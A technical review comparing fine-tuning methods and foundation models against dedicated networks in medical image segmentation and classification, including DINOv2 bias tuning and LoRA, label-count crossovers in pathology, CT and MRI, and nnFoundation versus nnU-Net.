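Many options lie between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, tried seven settings of DINOv2-Small, a general-purpose encoder pretrained on 142 million photographs, varying the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 57,000. They used a single linear layer with 385 parameters as the decoder, so that the results would depend mainly on the encoder. They also compared the model with U-Nets.

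They trained it to outline polyps in colonoscopy images (1,305 training images), lesions in breast ultrasound (479) and skin lesions (2,075). The table gives the average Dice on two sets of polyp images from outside the training data. It leaves out a third set because all 60 of its images also appear in one of the other two.

| What is trained | Trained parameters | Share of the model | Dice on outside polyp images |
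|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only | 385 | 0.002% | 0.541 |
| Biases | 51,841 | 0.24% | 0.704 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 74,113 | 0.34% | 0.699 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 147,841 | 0.67% | 0.706 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 295,297 | 1.34% | 0.703 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 590,209 | 2.68% | 0.734 |
| Everything | 22,056,961 | 100% | 0.722 |

BitFit tunes only a network's biases, the constants added to each unit's input, and it achieved 84% of the best improvement over the frozen encoder. In breast ultrasound, it raised Dice by 12.4 and 7.9 points on two outside datasets and beat rank-32 LoRA on both. Changing a bias affects how readily an existing feature responds, but not which pattern it responds to. Getting most of the improvement from so small a change fits the idea that the encoder already has most of the features it needs. Skin lesions needed very little adaptation beyond the biases, although Kutlusan and Li had no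 comparable frozen result there.

The comparison probably makes bias tuning look better than it is, for two reasons. The frozen encoder had to rely on that minimal decoder and would have scored higher with a larger one. Kutlusan and Li also searched for the best learning rate for bias tuning in each domain, but not for LoRA or full fine-tuning. Each row of the table is a single run, and when they repeated one run with identical settings, Dice changed by up to 1.3 points. Bias tuning and the three lower LoRA ranks differ by much less than that.

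A comparison of LoRA at rank 32 with full fine-tuning used three random seeds and all five polyp test sets. LoRA's Dice was equal or higher on every set, by 0.1 to 1.3 points, while training 2.7% of the parameters. On the three outside sets, however, LoRA had significantly lower precision, by as much as 4.9 points, because its outlines included more of the tissue around the polyp.

The result depends on LoRA's rank. On skin lesions, full fine-tuning beat rank-8 LoRA on two of three test sets, again with three seeds. At rank 32, LoRA beat full fine-tuning on one of those two and matched it on the other. The result also depends on how the model is fully fine-tuned. In an early version of the study, Kutlusan and Li trained all layers at one learning rate for 15 epochs (passes through the training data), and full fine-tuning looked clearly worse. It caught up once they lowered the rate for the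 early layers, added a gradual warm-up and trained for longer.

Such a small set of changes is enough partly because full fine-tuning itself makes fairly simple changes. Kutlusan and Li took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights on the polyp task, kept only the 32 strongest directions of change in each matrix, and lost at most 0.7 Dice points. They also found that LoRA moved the encoder's internal representations further from the original than full fine-tuning did, at every layer block they measured. This contradicts the explanation that LoRA does well because it stays closer to the pretrained features.

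A model that needs more training can also appear to need more parameters. On BrEaST, one of the outside breast datasets, rank-16 LoRA led rank-4 LoRA by 3.0 Dice points after 20 epochs but by only 0.1 after 40. On the other outside breast dataset, the lead shrank from 2.3 to 1.4 points. The rank-4 model had mostly needed more training time. On the larger outside polyp dataset, however, rank 32's lead over rank 4 grew from 4.6 to 5.5 points, so the extra capacity seems to have been useful there.

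### Does the amount of data decide the method, or the dataset?

If training fewer weights protects against overfitting, lighter methods should do best when labels are scarce. Dutt, Ericsson and colleagues (2023) found this in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Image Analysis* when they trained two vision transformers to classify skin lesions, cutting the training set from 7,511 images to 75. With the smaller transformer, full fine-tuning was best on the full set, all methods tied at about 3,750 images, and below that LoRA and bias tuning both beat full fine-tuning, LoRA by up to 6%. With the larger transformer, LoRA overtook full fine-tuning at about 6,000 images, but bias tuning did so only below about 1,500.

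Teuber, Archit and Pape (2025), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Segment Anything Model for Biomedical Imaging*, contradict this. They adapted the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user marks with a click or a box, to six microscopy and six medical datasets. LoRA was the best of nine lighter methods, but full fine-tuning was generally as good or better. On the microscopy data, this held even with one image for training and one for validation. They conclude that the best method depends on the dataset, perhaps on its complexity, its size or how well the model does before adaptation.

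In their medical results, the benefit of retraining SAM depends even on how the user marks the target. With one click, average Dice is 0.521 with the encoder frozen, 0.673 with LoRA and 0.723 with full fine-tuning. With a box around the target, the gains are smaller (0.791, 0.826 and 0.830), presumably because the box supplies much of what the encoder would otherwise have to learn.

Kutlusan and Li agree with Teuber and colleagues, since in their own study the ranking of bias tuning and LoRA changed from one domain to the next. Some of Dutt and colleagues' results also support this view. With a ResNet-50, the best light method improved F1 by 22 points on the smallest dataset, 584 breast ultrasound images, which fits Dutt and colleagues' account. But it also improved F1 by 10 points on 9,852 retinal images and not at all on 5,809 skin photographs, so dataset size can't fully explain the gains.

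The two studies also differ in ways largely unrelated to either explanation. A single microscopy image can contain dozens of outlined cells, so it gives SAM much more to learn from than a classifier gets from one skin photograph with one diagnosis. SAM had also learned to outline objects before anyone adapted it, while the transformers had learned to classify photographs. Dutt and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method and found that light methods work best at rates about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does, whereas Teuber and colleagues chose a rate from a search with LoRA on one dataset.

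The number of updates may also explain the result. Dutt and colleagues used batches of 512 images, so a pass through 75 images is a single update. Full fine-tuning used a lower learning rate, so it may have had too few updates, much as rank-4 LoRA did in the breast experiment.

Settling the matter would take an experiment that cuts several datasets to the same sizes, say 100, 300 and 1,000 images, and adapts one pretrained model to each by every method. It would also need separate learning-rate searches, enough updates for every method to converge, and several random draws of images. Kutlusan and Li, however, compared the methods at only one training-set size per domain. Dutt and colleagues would be right if full fine-tuning overtook LoRA at about the same number of images in every dataset, and Teuber and colleagues would be right if each dataset kept its own ranking of methods at every size.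 The likeliest result is probably that full fine-tuning would overtake LoRA in many datasets but at very different sizes, given that switching to a larger transformer alone moved the crossover from 3,750 images to 6,000.

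## How many labels does it take to classify a scan or a tissue image?

The number of labels at which one fine-tuning method overtakes another varies between datasets, and the number at which a dedicated model catches up with a foundation model varies even more. In recent studies of medical image classification, a dedicated model caught up at a few thousand labelled examples per class in one case and never caught up in others. On some very small datasets, older networks were already ahead with about 100 images. Some of this variation is real, but some comes from which models the researchers compared and what they counted as a label.

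### When a dedicated network catches up

An ultrasound examination of the heart consists of short films from several standard positions, and software has to recognise the position before it can measure anything. In *Comparing Foundation Models for Medical Images*, Utseth, Vedal and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet built for this recognition task with foundation models pretrained on different kinds of images, varying the number of labelled training images. When labels were few, foundation models with only a linear probe beat the ResNet, even if they had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Models pretrained on images closer to heart ultrasound did better still.

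With enough labels, the ResNet was competitive on typical images, and it was smaller and faster. But the more general foundation models did well on difficult images that differed from the training data, so extra labels from the usual source may not give a dedicated network all the benefits of broad pretraining.

*CardioBench* (2025), a benchmark of foundation models for heart ultrasound, seems to contradict this, because general-purpose encoders did poorly there at telling the views apart. Both results can hold, since Utseth and colleagues found that a general encoder did worse than one pretrained on heart ultrasound but still beat a ResNet trained with only a few labelled examples.

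In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) measured the crossover for a different task, classifying single cells by type. They had 185,432 labelled cells in tissue from 303 patients with colorectal cancer, and gave each network a square of only 40 × 40 pixels around the cell. They trained eight network designs from random weights and adapted three pretrained encoders, including UNI, a pathology model with 303 million parameters. They adapted the encoders in two ways, with a linear probe alone and by retraining the last block of the network as well.

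Their horizontal axis shows the maximum number of cells that each cell type may contribute before augmentation (adding flipped and recoloured copies). With the 16 cell types in their results, a limit of 512 therefore allows up to 8,192 labelled cells in total, a fifth of which go into the validation set.

When the limit was 512 labelled cells per type or lower, every network trained from scratch scored lower than the foundation models, and UNI with its last block retrained had an F1 above 0.8. At limits of about 2,000 to 4,000, several conventional networks scored about the same as UNI's linear probe. A small transformer that the researchers designed for these tiny images matched the probe at 2,048 and scored higher than the retrained UNI at 4,096. The transformer overtook the retrained UNI somewhere between 33,000 and 66,000 labelled cells in total, or slightly fewer if some types fell short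 of the limit. The F1 scores at 4,096 were as follows.

| Model | Starting weights | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small custom transformer | Random | 0.92 |
| UNI, last block retrained | Pathology and other images | 0.78 |
| ResNet-RS50, last stage retrained | ImageNet | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | Random | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Random | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Random | 0.57 |
| UNI, linear probe | Pathology and other images | 0.52 |
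| CTransPath, last block retrained | Pathology images | 0.15 |
| CTransPath, linear probe | Pathology images | 0.01 |

Whether there is a crossover depends on the choice of dedicated network. UNI, with its last block retrained, stays ahead of the conventional designs at every training-set size, but not ahead of the custom transformer. The custom transformer has 1.9 million parameters and takes 1.8 milliseconds per cell, compared with 24.9 for UNI.

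Kagiyama and colleagues attribute the crossover to scale. Their foundation models take images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the team had to enlarge each 40 × 40 pixel cell image 5.6 times in both directions, which adds no detail. A pretrained encoder also relies on a cell's surroundings, and images this small show almost none. If this explanation is right, the result applies mainly to tiny images and may not hold for pathology in general.

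There are also reasons to doubt the exact crossover point in the table. The researchers never fine-tuned all of UNI, although in summarising earlier work they recommend full fine-tuning or training from scratch above 10,000 patches, and they had several times that many. They also appear to have split the data by cell and not by patient, so cells from one slide could be in both the training and validation sets, and the squares around two neighbouring cells could overlap. A network that can adjust all its weights would benefit most from such a leak. That might help explain why a transformer trained from scratch beat a ConvNeXt by 31 points of F1 on the same cells, even though transformers usually need more data.

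UNI's own curve is also odd. Its F1 fell from above 0.8 at the smallest size limits to 0.78 at 4,096, despite having at least eight times as many labels. Each limit has its own validation set and includes only cell types that supply at least 5% of the limit, so the list of types can change from one limit to the next. The points on the curve may therefore come from slightly different tests.

CTransPath's score probably reflects a fault in the set-up. Its linear probe had an F1 of about 0.01, the same as a model would get by giving every cell the same label in a dataset with roughly equal numbers of 16 cell types. Kagiyama and colleagues blame its architecture, but an encoder pretrained on 15 million pathology images should do better than a constant guess. A mistake in loading the weights or preparing the images seems at least as likely.

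The same study tested whether pretraining protects against blur, which is common when part of a slide is out of focus. The researchers applied increasingly strong Gaussian blur at the 4,096 limit, either before or after shrinking the image to 40 pixels. Mild blur, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 pixels, lowered F1 by at most 0.014 in the three models reported in detail. With 1.6-pixel blur applied before shrinking, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.58 for the custom transformer, from 0.78 to 0.47 for UNI and from 0.55 to 0.44 for the ResNet. Pretraining gave no protection here, as UNI lost about 40% of its score, slightly more than the custom transformer and nearly twice as much as the ResNet.

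### One patch or ten patients

A pathology slide yields thousands of patches, so teams often freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. Many pathology comparisons therefore involve two frozen encoders and no model trained from scratch.

Nicke, Michelsen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC*, compared a foundation model with an ImageNet model for detecting squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck. The foundation model, Tissue Concepts, is a transformer with 88 million parameters that was trained on several labelled medical datasets, none of which showed this cancer. The other model had the same architecture but ImageNet weights. Each model converted every patch of a slide into 1,024 numbers, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) was trained on these numbers to separate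 tumour from normal tissue. The 33,737 patches came from 390 slides from 112 patients, on which the tumours had been outlined by hand.

The researchers first counted labels by patch, repeating each experiment ten times and testing on 800 other patches:

| Patches per class | AUROC, Tissue Concepts | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

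Given one labelled patch of tumour and one of normal tissue, Tissue Concepts beat ImageNet features that had 4,096 of each. Taken literally, this means it needed over 4,000 times fewer labelled patches. The single-patch result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.15), but the lead was reliable with four patches.

They then counted the training data by patient, putting all of a patient's patches in either the training set or the test set. Tissue Concepts passed an AUROC of 0.90 with 10 patients. ImageNet features reached 0.87 with 50 patients and never averaged above 0.90. Counting by patient changed the multiplier to more than 5, although the encoders and slides were the same.

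ImageNet features did much better in the second experiment, with AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.87. The amount of data can't easily explain this, since fifty patients supply roughly 15,000 patches, less than twice as many as the largest patch experiment used. Nicke and colleagues suggest that averaging over a patient evens out the differences between patches. The scoring may matter more, because in the second experiment they computed AUROC within each test patient and then averaged the results. The classifier therefore only had to rank a patient's tumour above the same patient's normal tissue, and differences in staining between patients, which could easily mislead ImageNet features, largely cancel out.

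The patch-level figures also warrant some caution. On the balanced test set, a classifier using ImageNet features and 4,096 patches per class had an accuracy of 75% but an AUROC of only 0.67, when an AUROC of at least 0.75 would be normal at that accuracy.

Performance levelled off at about 10 patients for both encoders. This may be the most useful finding for a hospital, because it suggests that outlining more tumours of the same kind adds little beyond that. The comparison doesn't show how a fully fine-tuned network would do, and frozen ImageNet features are a weak baseline in pathology. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* that features from even DINOv3, a much stronger general-purpose encoder, degrade on whole slides. In the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, fine-tuning an ImageNet network closed about two thirds of its gap to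 a medical foundation model.

### How far a tenth of the labels goes on CT

In *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) compared their pretrained model, TANGERINE, with networks trained from scratch and with other pretrained models. TANGERINE was pretrained on 98,588 CT volumes by reconstructing the hidden 75% of each volume. They then fine-tuned it on 100%, 40% and 10% of the training labels for several tasks. The networks trained from scratch included a ResNet-50 and one with the same architecture as TANGERINE. The most general of the other pretrained models was a Google model based on Gemini and pretrained on 657,719 CT scans, which they used with frozen embeddings.

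The clearest saving came from a task with 920 scans, in which the model had to detect interstitial lung abnormalities, early changes that can precede scarring of the lungs. About half the scans were for training, so 10% is roughly 46. With those 46, TANGERINE beat every rival trained on all 460 or so. Against its from-scratch twin, that makes the multiplier more than 10. (If the researchers kept the full validation set of about 92 scans, the number of labels used is nearer 140.)

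Other tasks gave weaker results. The scan counts below are approximate, and follow from the dataset sizes and splits in the paper.

| Task | Training scans at 100% | TANGERINE with fewer labels | Google model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstitial lung abnormalities | 460 | With 10%, beat all rivals at 100% | No |
| Lung cancer within a year, London | 1,900 (156 with cancer) | With 40%, no significant difference from the best rival at 100% | No |
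| 18 findings, Turkey | 39,400 | With 10%, comparable to the Google model at 100% | Yes |
| 17 findings, US | 1,800 | With 40%, behind the Google model; with 10%, no significant difference | Yes |
| Calcified heart arteries, US | 105 | With 40% or 10%, no significant difference from the Google model | Yes |

Data-sharing rules kept the London scans off Google's servers, so the strongest competing general model could not be tested on them. This was the only task where TANGERINE, with 10% of the labels, beat every model it was compared with. On the tasks where the general model was tested, TANGERINE with 10% of the labels at best matched it.

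TANGERINE also had an advantage on the first three rows because its pretraining data included other London scans from the same screening study, as well as the Turkish training scans themselves, without their labels. A hospital with a large archive could also pretrain on its own scans, so this is a legitimate way to save labels, but the saving may be smaller for a hospital whose scans were not in the pretraining data.

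"No significant difference" is weak evidence here that the models perform equally well. The heart artery task has about 84 test scans, and another cancer task, from an American trial, has 18 cancers in its test set. The significance tests compare five training runs of each model, so they account for random variation between runs but not for the chance involved in which patients ended up in the test set.

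The from-scratch networks may also have been a weak baseline. TANGERINE's architecture has about 312 million parameters, and training it from random weights on 460 scans is very unlikely to work. McConnell and colleagues report that the weaker models fitted their training scans while their error on the validation scans stayed flat or rose. TANGERINE itself needed only 5 to 10 passes through the data. A multiplier above 10 is still a real saving over a network that barely learns, but it might have been lower against a smaller model with careful regularisation.

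Training a small classifier on embeddings from TANGERINE's frozen encoder usually gave the second-best result on data like the pretraining scans, behind the fully fine-tuned version, except for cancer. A small tumour takes up very few voxels in a chest scan, especially after the researchers shrank every scan to 256 voxels a side, so an embedding of the whole chest may well not capture it.

### Brain MRI with the full dataset

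If pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels needed, its advantage should shrink as the labelled dataset grows. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuro-JEPA, a model pretrained on 1.55 million MRI sequences from 282,693 patients. It learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden regions of the brain, whereas masked reconstruction predicts their pixels.

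With few labels, Neuro-JEPA's AUROC was up to 15% higher than that of the best earlier brain model. The largest gains were for multiple sclerosis and gliosis (scarring of brain tissue), both among the tasks from Massachusetts General Hospital. With all the training data, its average lead across that hospital's 45 combinations of task and scan type ranged from 1.6% over NeuroVFM to 8.5%, depending on the rival. Comparing a best case with averages exaggerates how much the lead shrank, but the theory does predict a smaller lead with more labels.

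These leads are over other foundation models. Huang and colleagues also trained a convolutional network designed for brain scans from scratch on each task. On the public datasets, Neuro-JEPA was the only one of four foundation models that beat this network on average. NeuroVFM, one of the three that didn't, was pretrained on about 5 million scans, but it was also the only one of the four that the researchers did not fully fine-tune in their main comparison. For these three models, the crossover, the number of labels at which the dedicated network catches up, is no larger than an ordinary research dataset.

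### Small datasets where older networks did well

Predicting what will happen to a patient is harder than naming what an image shows, because the outcome depends on much that the image doesn't show. *Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) covers six such prediction tasks, all based on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. It compares eight foundation models, including three sizes of DINOv2 and several medical versions of CLIP, with three convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The convolutional networks all started from ImageNet weights, so the comparison is between newer and older pretraining.

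The researchers conclude that convolutional networks with full fine-tuning do best on extremely small and very unbalanced datasets. Averaging the fully fine-tuned scores in their results gives the following picture. The scores appear to be areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. This measure summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, and guessing scores the percentage of positive cases. (The paper labels them as Matthews correlations, for which guessing would score 0, but its lowest values lie close to the share of positives in each task.)

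| Outcome | X-rays | X-rays with the bad outcome | Convolutional networks | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 99 | 28 | 74 | 56 |
| Death in intensive care | 389 | 146 | 61 | 44 |
| Death, one X-ray per patient | 1,365 | 182 | 55 | 41 |
| Death, six Italian hospitals | 1,585 | 249 | 61 | 36 |
| Severe disease, same hospitals | 1,585 | 746 | 77 | 74 |
| Death, all X-rays | 13,639 | 4,897 | 59 | 57 |

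The convolutional networks lead by 14 to 25 points on the four tasks with fewer than 250 bad outcomes, and by 2 to 4 points on the other two. This reverses the usual pattern, in which foundation models lead by the most when labels are scarce.

When the best setting is chosen for each task, however, the best foundation model beats the best convolutional network on five of the six tasks. It loses only on predicting deaths in the Italian hospitals, where it scores 64 against 67. This comparison favours the foundation models, because their best result is picked from 73 combinations of model and fine-tuning method, compared with 18 for the convolutional networks. The winners' scores on the smaller tasks typically vary by around 20 points between test folds, so luck will have a large effect on which of the 73 scores best. On the 99 X-rays, for example, the best foundation model scores 87 and the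 best convolutional network 83, with standard deviations of 21 and 29.

How the models were trained probably explains much of the foundation models' poor average. Every model and method used the same optimiser and initial learning rate, which is unlikely to have suited them all, and some runs plainly failed. On the 1,365 X-rays, BioMedCLIP scored 39 with a linear probe but only 13 to 15 with LoRA, when guessing would score 13. LoRA trains the same last layer as a linear probe, plus additional weights, so it should do at least about as well. The features contained medical information that the LoRA training failed to use.

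Even so, the result is a useful warning for a team with 100 images. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-18 scored 81 on the smallest task with no special tuning, while the foundation models trained the same way scored from 35 to 76. The researchers also trained the foundation models on 2 to 32 X-rays per class. Scores were low and erratic, with linear probes doing best overall, but the researchers did not test the convolutional networks this way.

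### What the winning cases share

The foundation models had their largest leads when their pretraining images resembled the task's images in both scale and subject. Tissue Concepts was given tissue patches at a suitable magnification, and TANGERINE was given whole-chest scans from the same screening programme as its pretraining scans. UNI was also pretrained on tissue, but its task images were single cells enlarged to several times their size. In the error model above, a poor match raises the lowest error that a frozen or nearly frozen encoder can reach, so a dedicated network needs fewer labels to outperform it.

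The foundation models' largest leads also came from comparisons with weak baselines, such as frozen ImageNet features or a very large network with random weights. Most of the lead disappeared when the baseline was an older pretrained network with full fine-tuning, as in the COVID-19 study. A specialised network trained from scratch matched three of the four brain models. None of the studies fully tuned both kinds of model at every training size, which would be needed to reliably identify the size at which one overtakes the other.

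Whether a team reaches the crossover depends heavily on what it has to label. One slide can hold thousands of cells, and Kagiyama and colleagues had software mark them first so that experts only had to correct the marks. A project of that kind can collect a few thousand examples of each cell type, but a team can't realistically find a few thousand patients with early lung scarring. For most diagnoses made one patient at a time, the foundation model is likely to stay ahead with as many labels as the hospital can afford, provided that the team adapts it properly.

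The table below shows where each crossover fell.

| Task | Rival to the foundation model | Where the rival caught up |
|---|---|---|
| View in a heart ultrasound | ResNet built for the task | With ample labels, on typical images |
| Type of a single cell | Custom transformer from scratch | 2,048 to 4,096 cells per type, against UNI with its last block retrained |
| Type of a single cell | Conventional networks from scratch | About 2,000 to 4,000 cells per type against UNI's linear probe; never consistently once its last block was retrained |
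| Head and neck cancer, by patch | Frozen ImageNet features | Not by 4,096 patches per class |
| Head and neck cancer, by patient | Frozen ImageNet features | Not by 50 patients, against Tissue Concepts with 10 |
| Interstitial lung abnormalities on CT | Same network from scratch | Not by about 460 scans, against TANGERINE with about 46 |
| Brain MRI, public datasets | Convolutional network from scratch | By the full dataset against three foundation models; not against Neuro-JEPA |
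| COVID-19 outcomes from X-rays | ImageNet networks, fully fine-tuned | Ahead on average from 99 X-rays; behind on five of six tasks when each side uses its best setting |

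## Do foundation models outline organs and lesions better than nnU-Net?

One foundation model now outlines organs and lesions better than nnU-Net, by about two Dice points on average across 34 datasets. A little over half of that lead comes from pretraining. Seven earlier foundation models, tested in the same way, did not beat nnU-Net. These results are weaker than those in classification, where foundation models often stayed ahead of dedicated models with as many labels as a team could collect.

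### Why outlining is a hard test for pretraining

Segmentation, or outlining, gives a network trained from scratch far more to learn from than a diagnosis does, because each scan contains millions of labelled voxels. Even a few dozen scans can teach the network a good deal about textures and edges, which is mostly what it would learn from pretraining.

An outline also has to be accurate to the millimetre, so the encoder must preserve where each boundary runs, whereas for a diagnosis it can condense the scan into a short summary. Many transformers lose some of this detail at the first step, when they divide the scan into blocks. The one discussed below uses blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, so at a resolution of 1 mm a small metastasis fits inside one block.

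Pretraining also usually covers only part of the network, the encoder. The decoder, which turns the encoder's features back into a full-size outline, typically starts from random weights. nnU-Net fits the network's shape to each dataset, while a pretrained network normally has a shape that its developers fixed in advance.

### nnFoundation against nnU-Net

The low-data experiments described earlier were a small part of the work on nnFoundation. Harsy and colleagues collected 3.27 million scan volumes from 125 sources and discarded about a third of them, including 88,477 that duplicated scans in known test collections. The remaining 2.1 million are 72% MRI, 27% CT and 2% PET.

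They first compared three pretraining methods on about 630,000 public volumes, with a separate team working on each method. Masked reconstruction beat self-distillation and contrastive learning, so they used it to pretrain a 102-million-parameter convolutional network and a 674-million-parameter transformer on all the data. A convolutional network almost seven times larger was no better overall, so they kept the original. The smaller network took about 500 GPU-hours to pretrain, compared with 12,500 for the transformer.

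The evaluation covers 108 datasets. Of these, 34 test segmentation, 9 detection, 8 classification, 5 retrieval of similar scans and 2 report writing. The other 50 cover changes of hospital or scanner, microscopy and tests by outside partners. These 50 include 9 datasets that the team used during development.

For segmentation, the researchers used half of each dataset for training, or between 10 and about 750 scans. They fully fine-tuned every pretrained model. The table gives the average Dice score over the 34 datasets.

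| Model | Starting weights | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation, convolutional | Pretrained | 0.715 |
| Same network | Random | 0.704 |
| nnU-Net, default settings | Random | 0.696 |
| CT-FM | Pretrained | 0.685 |
| Merlin | Pretrained | 0.680 |
| nnFoundation, transformer | Pretrained | 0.674 |
| VISTA3D | Pretrained | 0.665 |
| SwinUNETR | Pretrained | 0.618 |
| nnFoundation's transformer | Random | 0.585 |

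The convolutional nnFoundation scored 1.9 Dice points higher than the default nnU-Net. CT-FM, the best of the seven earlier foundation models, scored 1.1 points lower than nnU-Net. Even VISTA3D, pretrained on outlined CT scans, scored 3.1 points lower than nnU-Net.

The second row shows that pretraining accounts for about 1.1 of the 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.7). The convolutional nnFoundation has the architecture of ResEnc-L, a newer nnU-Net preset, so without pretraining it is in effect an up-to-date nnU-Net. That version beats the default nnU-Net by 0.8 points. The confidence interval accounts for chance in which patients ended up in the test sets, but not for the team's choice of 34 datasets.

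Pretraining made almost no difference on some of the datasets included in the average. On a set of brain tumour MRI scans, the pretrained network scored 0.735, its twin 0.733 and the default nnU-Net 0.739. On a heart MRI dataset with only ten training scans, the three scored 0.930, 0.924 and 0.927. Pretraining doesn't necessarily help much when labels are few if the structure is easy enough to learn from ten examples.

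The transformer gained far more from pretraining, 8.9 points, but still finished behind both versions of nnU-Net. A study that compared it only with the same model trained from scratch would have shown a large benefit from pretraining, but not that nnU-Net is the better choice for this task.

### Who ran the comparison

The nnFoundation team includes Fabian Isensee and other creators of nnU-Net, so they probably ran the nnU-Net baseline properly. They had an obvious interest in their new model's success, but also some interest in nnU-Net's.

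Harsy and colleagues ran all the rival foundation models themselves, inside nnU-Net's framework, with learning rates taken from the original papers or from small searches. At least one rival, MIS-FM, failed in another part of the study, where its AUROC was exactly 0.500 on all eight classification datasets, which means it learned nothing. The larger versions of another, VoCo, either did not train properly or did not fit in memory. The finding that pretraining improves the nnU-Net architecture still seems solid, but the finding that no earlier foundation model beats nnU-Net may partly reflect how well the team trained other people's models.

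Outside partners, including Siemens Healthineers, also tested nnFoundation on their own data without the core team's involvement. They compared each pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch. Pretraining helped overall, especially when few labels were available, but the results varied more than in the main study.

### The pancreas example

Harsy and colleagues use a CT dataset of the pancreas and its tumours to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the network's architecture. The voxels in these scans are much longer in one direction than in the other two, so the scans have the least detail in that direction. A network with a fixed architecture shrinks the image equally in all three directions and, after several rounds, loses too much of that detail. nnU-Net's planner adjusts for the uneven spacing by shrinking that direction less.

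The researchers tested all four combinations, with these Dice scores (multiplied by 100):

| Network shape | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56.5 | 61.8 | 5.3 |
| Adapted to the dataset | 63.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| **Gain from adapting the shape** | **7.2** | **5.2** | |

Pretraining on 2.1 million volumes raised the score less here than giving the network the right shape, which needs no pretraining data. Even with the right shape, the pretrained network scored 1.9 points below an nnU-Net with no pretraining. The gains from the two changes made separately add up to 12.5 points, but making both raised the score by only 10.5, so pretraining must have been making up for part of the loss caused by the wrong shape.

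Pretrained weights fit only the network shape they were trained in, but the software can adapt them to the planned network without further pretraining. For example, if the pretrained network has a 3 × 3 × 3 filter and the planned network needs a 1 × 3 × 3 filter, the software averages the 27 weights along the first direction, which leaves 9. If the planned network has fewer stages than the pretrained one, the software drops the surplus stages. If it has more, the extra stages start from random weights.

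The pancreas is an extreme case. Over all 34 datasets, adapting the shape of the pretrained network added 1.2 Dice points on average, and it matched or improved the result on 27 of them. Once the shape is right, pretraining adds about the same amount, 1.1 points. It added 3.3 points in the full-data experiment mentioned earlier, but that experiment appears to have used fixed shapes, which probably left pretraining more room to improve the result.

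The adaptation also affects the ranking. The earlier foundation models all used fixed shapes, whereas the 0.715 in the table appears to be for the adapted version of nnFoundation. Without the adaptation, nnFoundation would score about 0.703, still ahead of CT-FM and the default nnU-Net but level with the up-to-date nnU-Net trained from scratch. A team that downloads a pretrained network and doesn't adapt its shape may therefore get no better outlines than it would with nnU-Net.

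### Shorter training

nnU-Net normally trains for 1,000 epochs. With 150, the convolutional nnFoundation kept 99.16% of its full score on average, and it still beat the networks that Harsy and colleagues had trained from scratch on the full schedule. For a team that trains many models, cutting 85% of the computing is probably a bigger practical benefit than one Dice point.

However, the 0.84% loss is larger than it sounds, because on a Dice of about 0.71 it equals 0.6 points, roughly half of what pretraining added. A team that wants most of the time saving has to give up some accuracy.

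### The same pretraining made a classifier worse

The team also fine-tuned both networks to classify scans from eight datasets. Pretraining raised the transformer's AUROC by 8.3 points (0.083), the largest benefit in the study after the transformer's gain in segmentation. It lowered the convolutional network's AUROC by 4.8 points.

| Network | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.665 | 0.748 |
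| Convolutional | 0.729 | 0.681 |

The second row shows negative transfer, in which pretraining makes the final model worse than if it had started from random weights. Harsy and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the pretraining task and diagnosis. Filling in missing voxels trains a network to focus on local detail, which convolutional networks already favour, while a diagnosis often depends on the whole scan. CT-FM, which is also convolutional, offers some support for this explanation. Its developers used contrastive pretraining, which compares whole pieces of scans, and it reached 0.749.

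The explanation is still a guess, because nobody tested it by pretraining the same convolutional network on the same 2.1 million volumes with a different objective. Fine-tuning for classification lasted only 5,000 steps, which may also have been too few for the network to unlearn what the task didn't require.

The pretrained transformer leads a convolutional network by 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6. Its 8.3-point lead over a large transformer trained from scratch overstates what a hospital would gain. A team with no foundation model would have no reason to train that transformer, since the convolutional network does much better.

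### How far a frozen encoder gets

Separate fine-tuned networks for every organ are expensive to maintain, so some developers want one frozen encoder that serves every task, with only a small decoder trained for each. The VoxForge model is a transformer with 388 million parameters, pretrained by self-distillation on 235,000 public volumes, first on MRI alone and later on CT. *VoxForge* compares it with other frozen encoders, each with a decoder trained on the same labelled scans.

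The largest comparison across different amounts of labelled data uses CT scans with 20 outlined structures, including the liver and gallbladder. The Dice scores, multiplied by 100, come from 34 test scans.

| Training scans | VoxForge | nnFoundation, convolutional | nnFoundation, transformer | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| 29 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| 293 | 91.5 | 89.4 | 89.5 | 87.6 |

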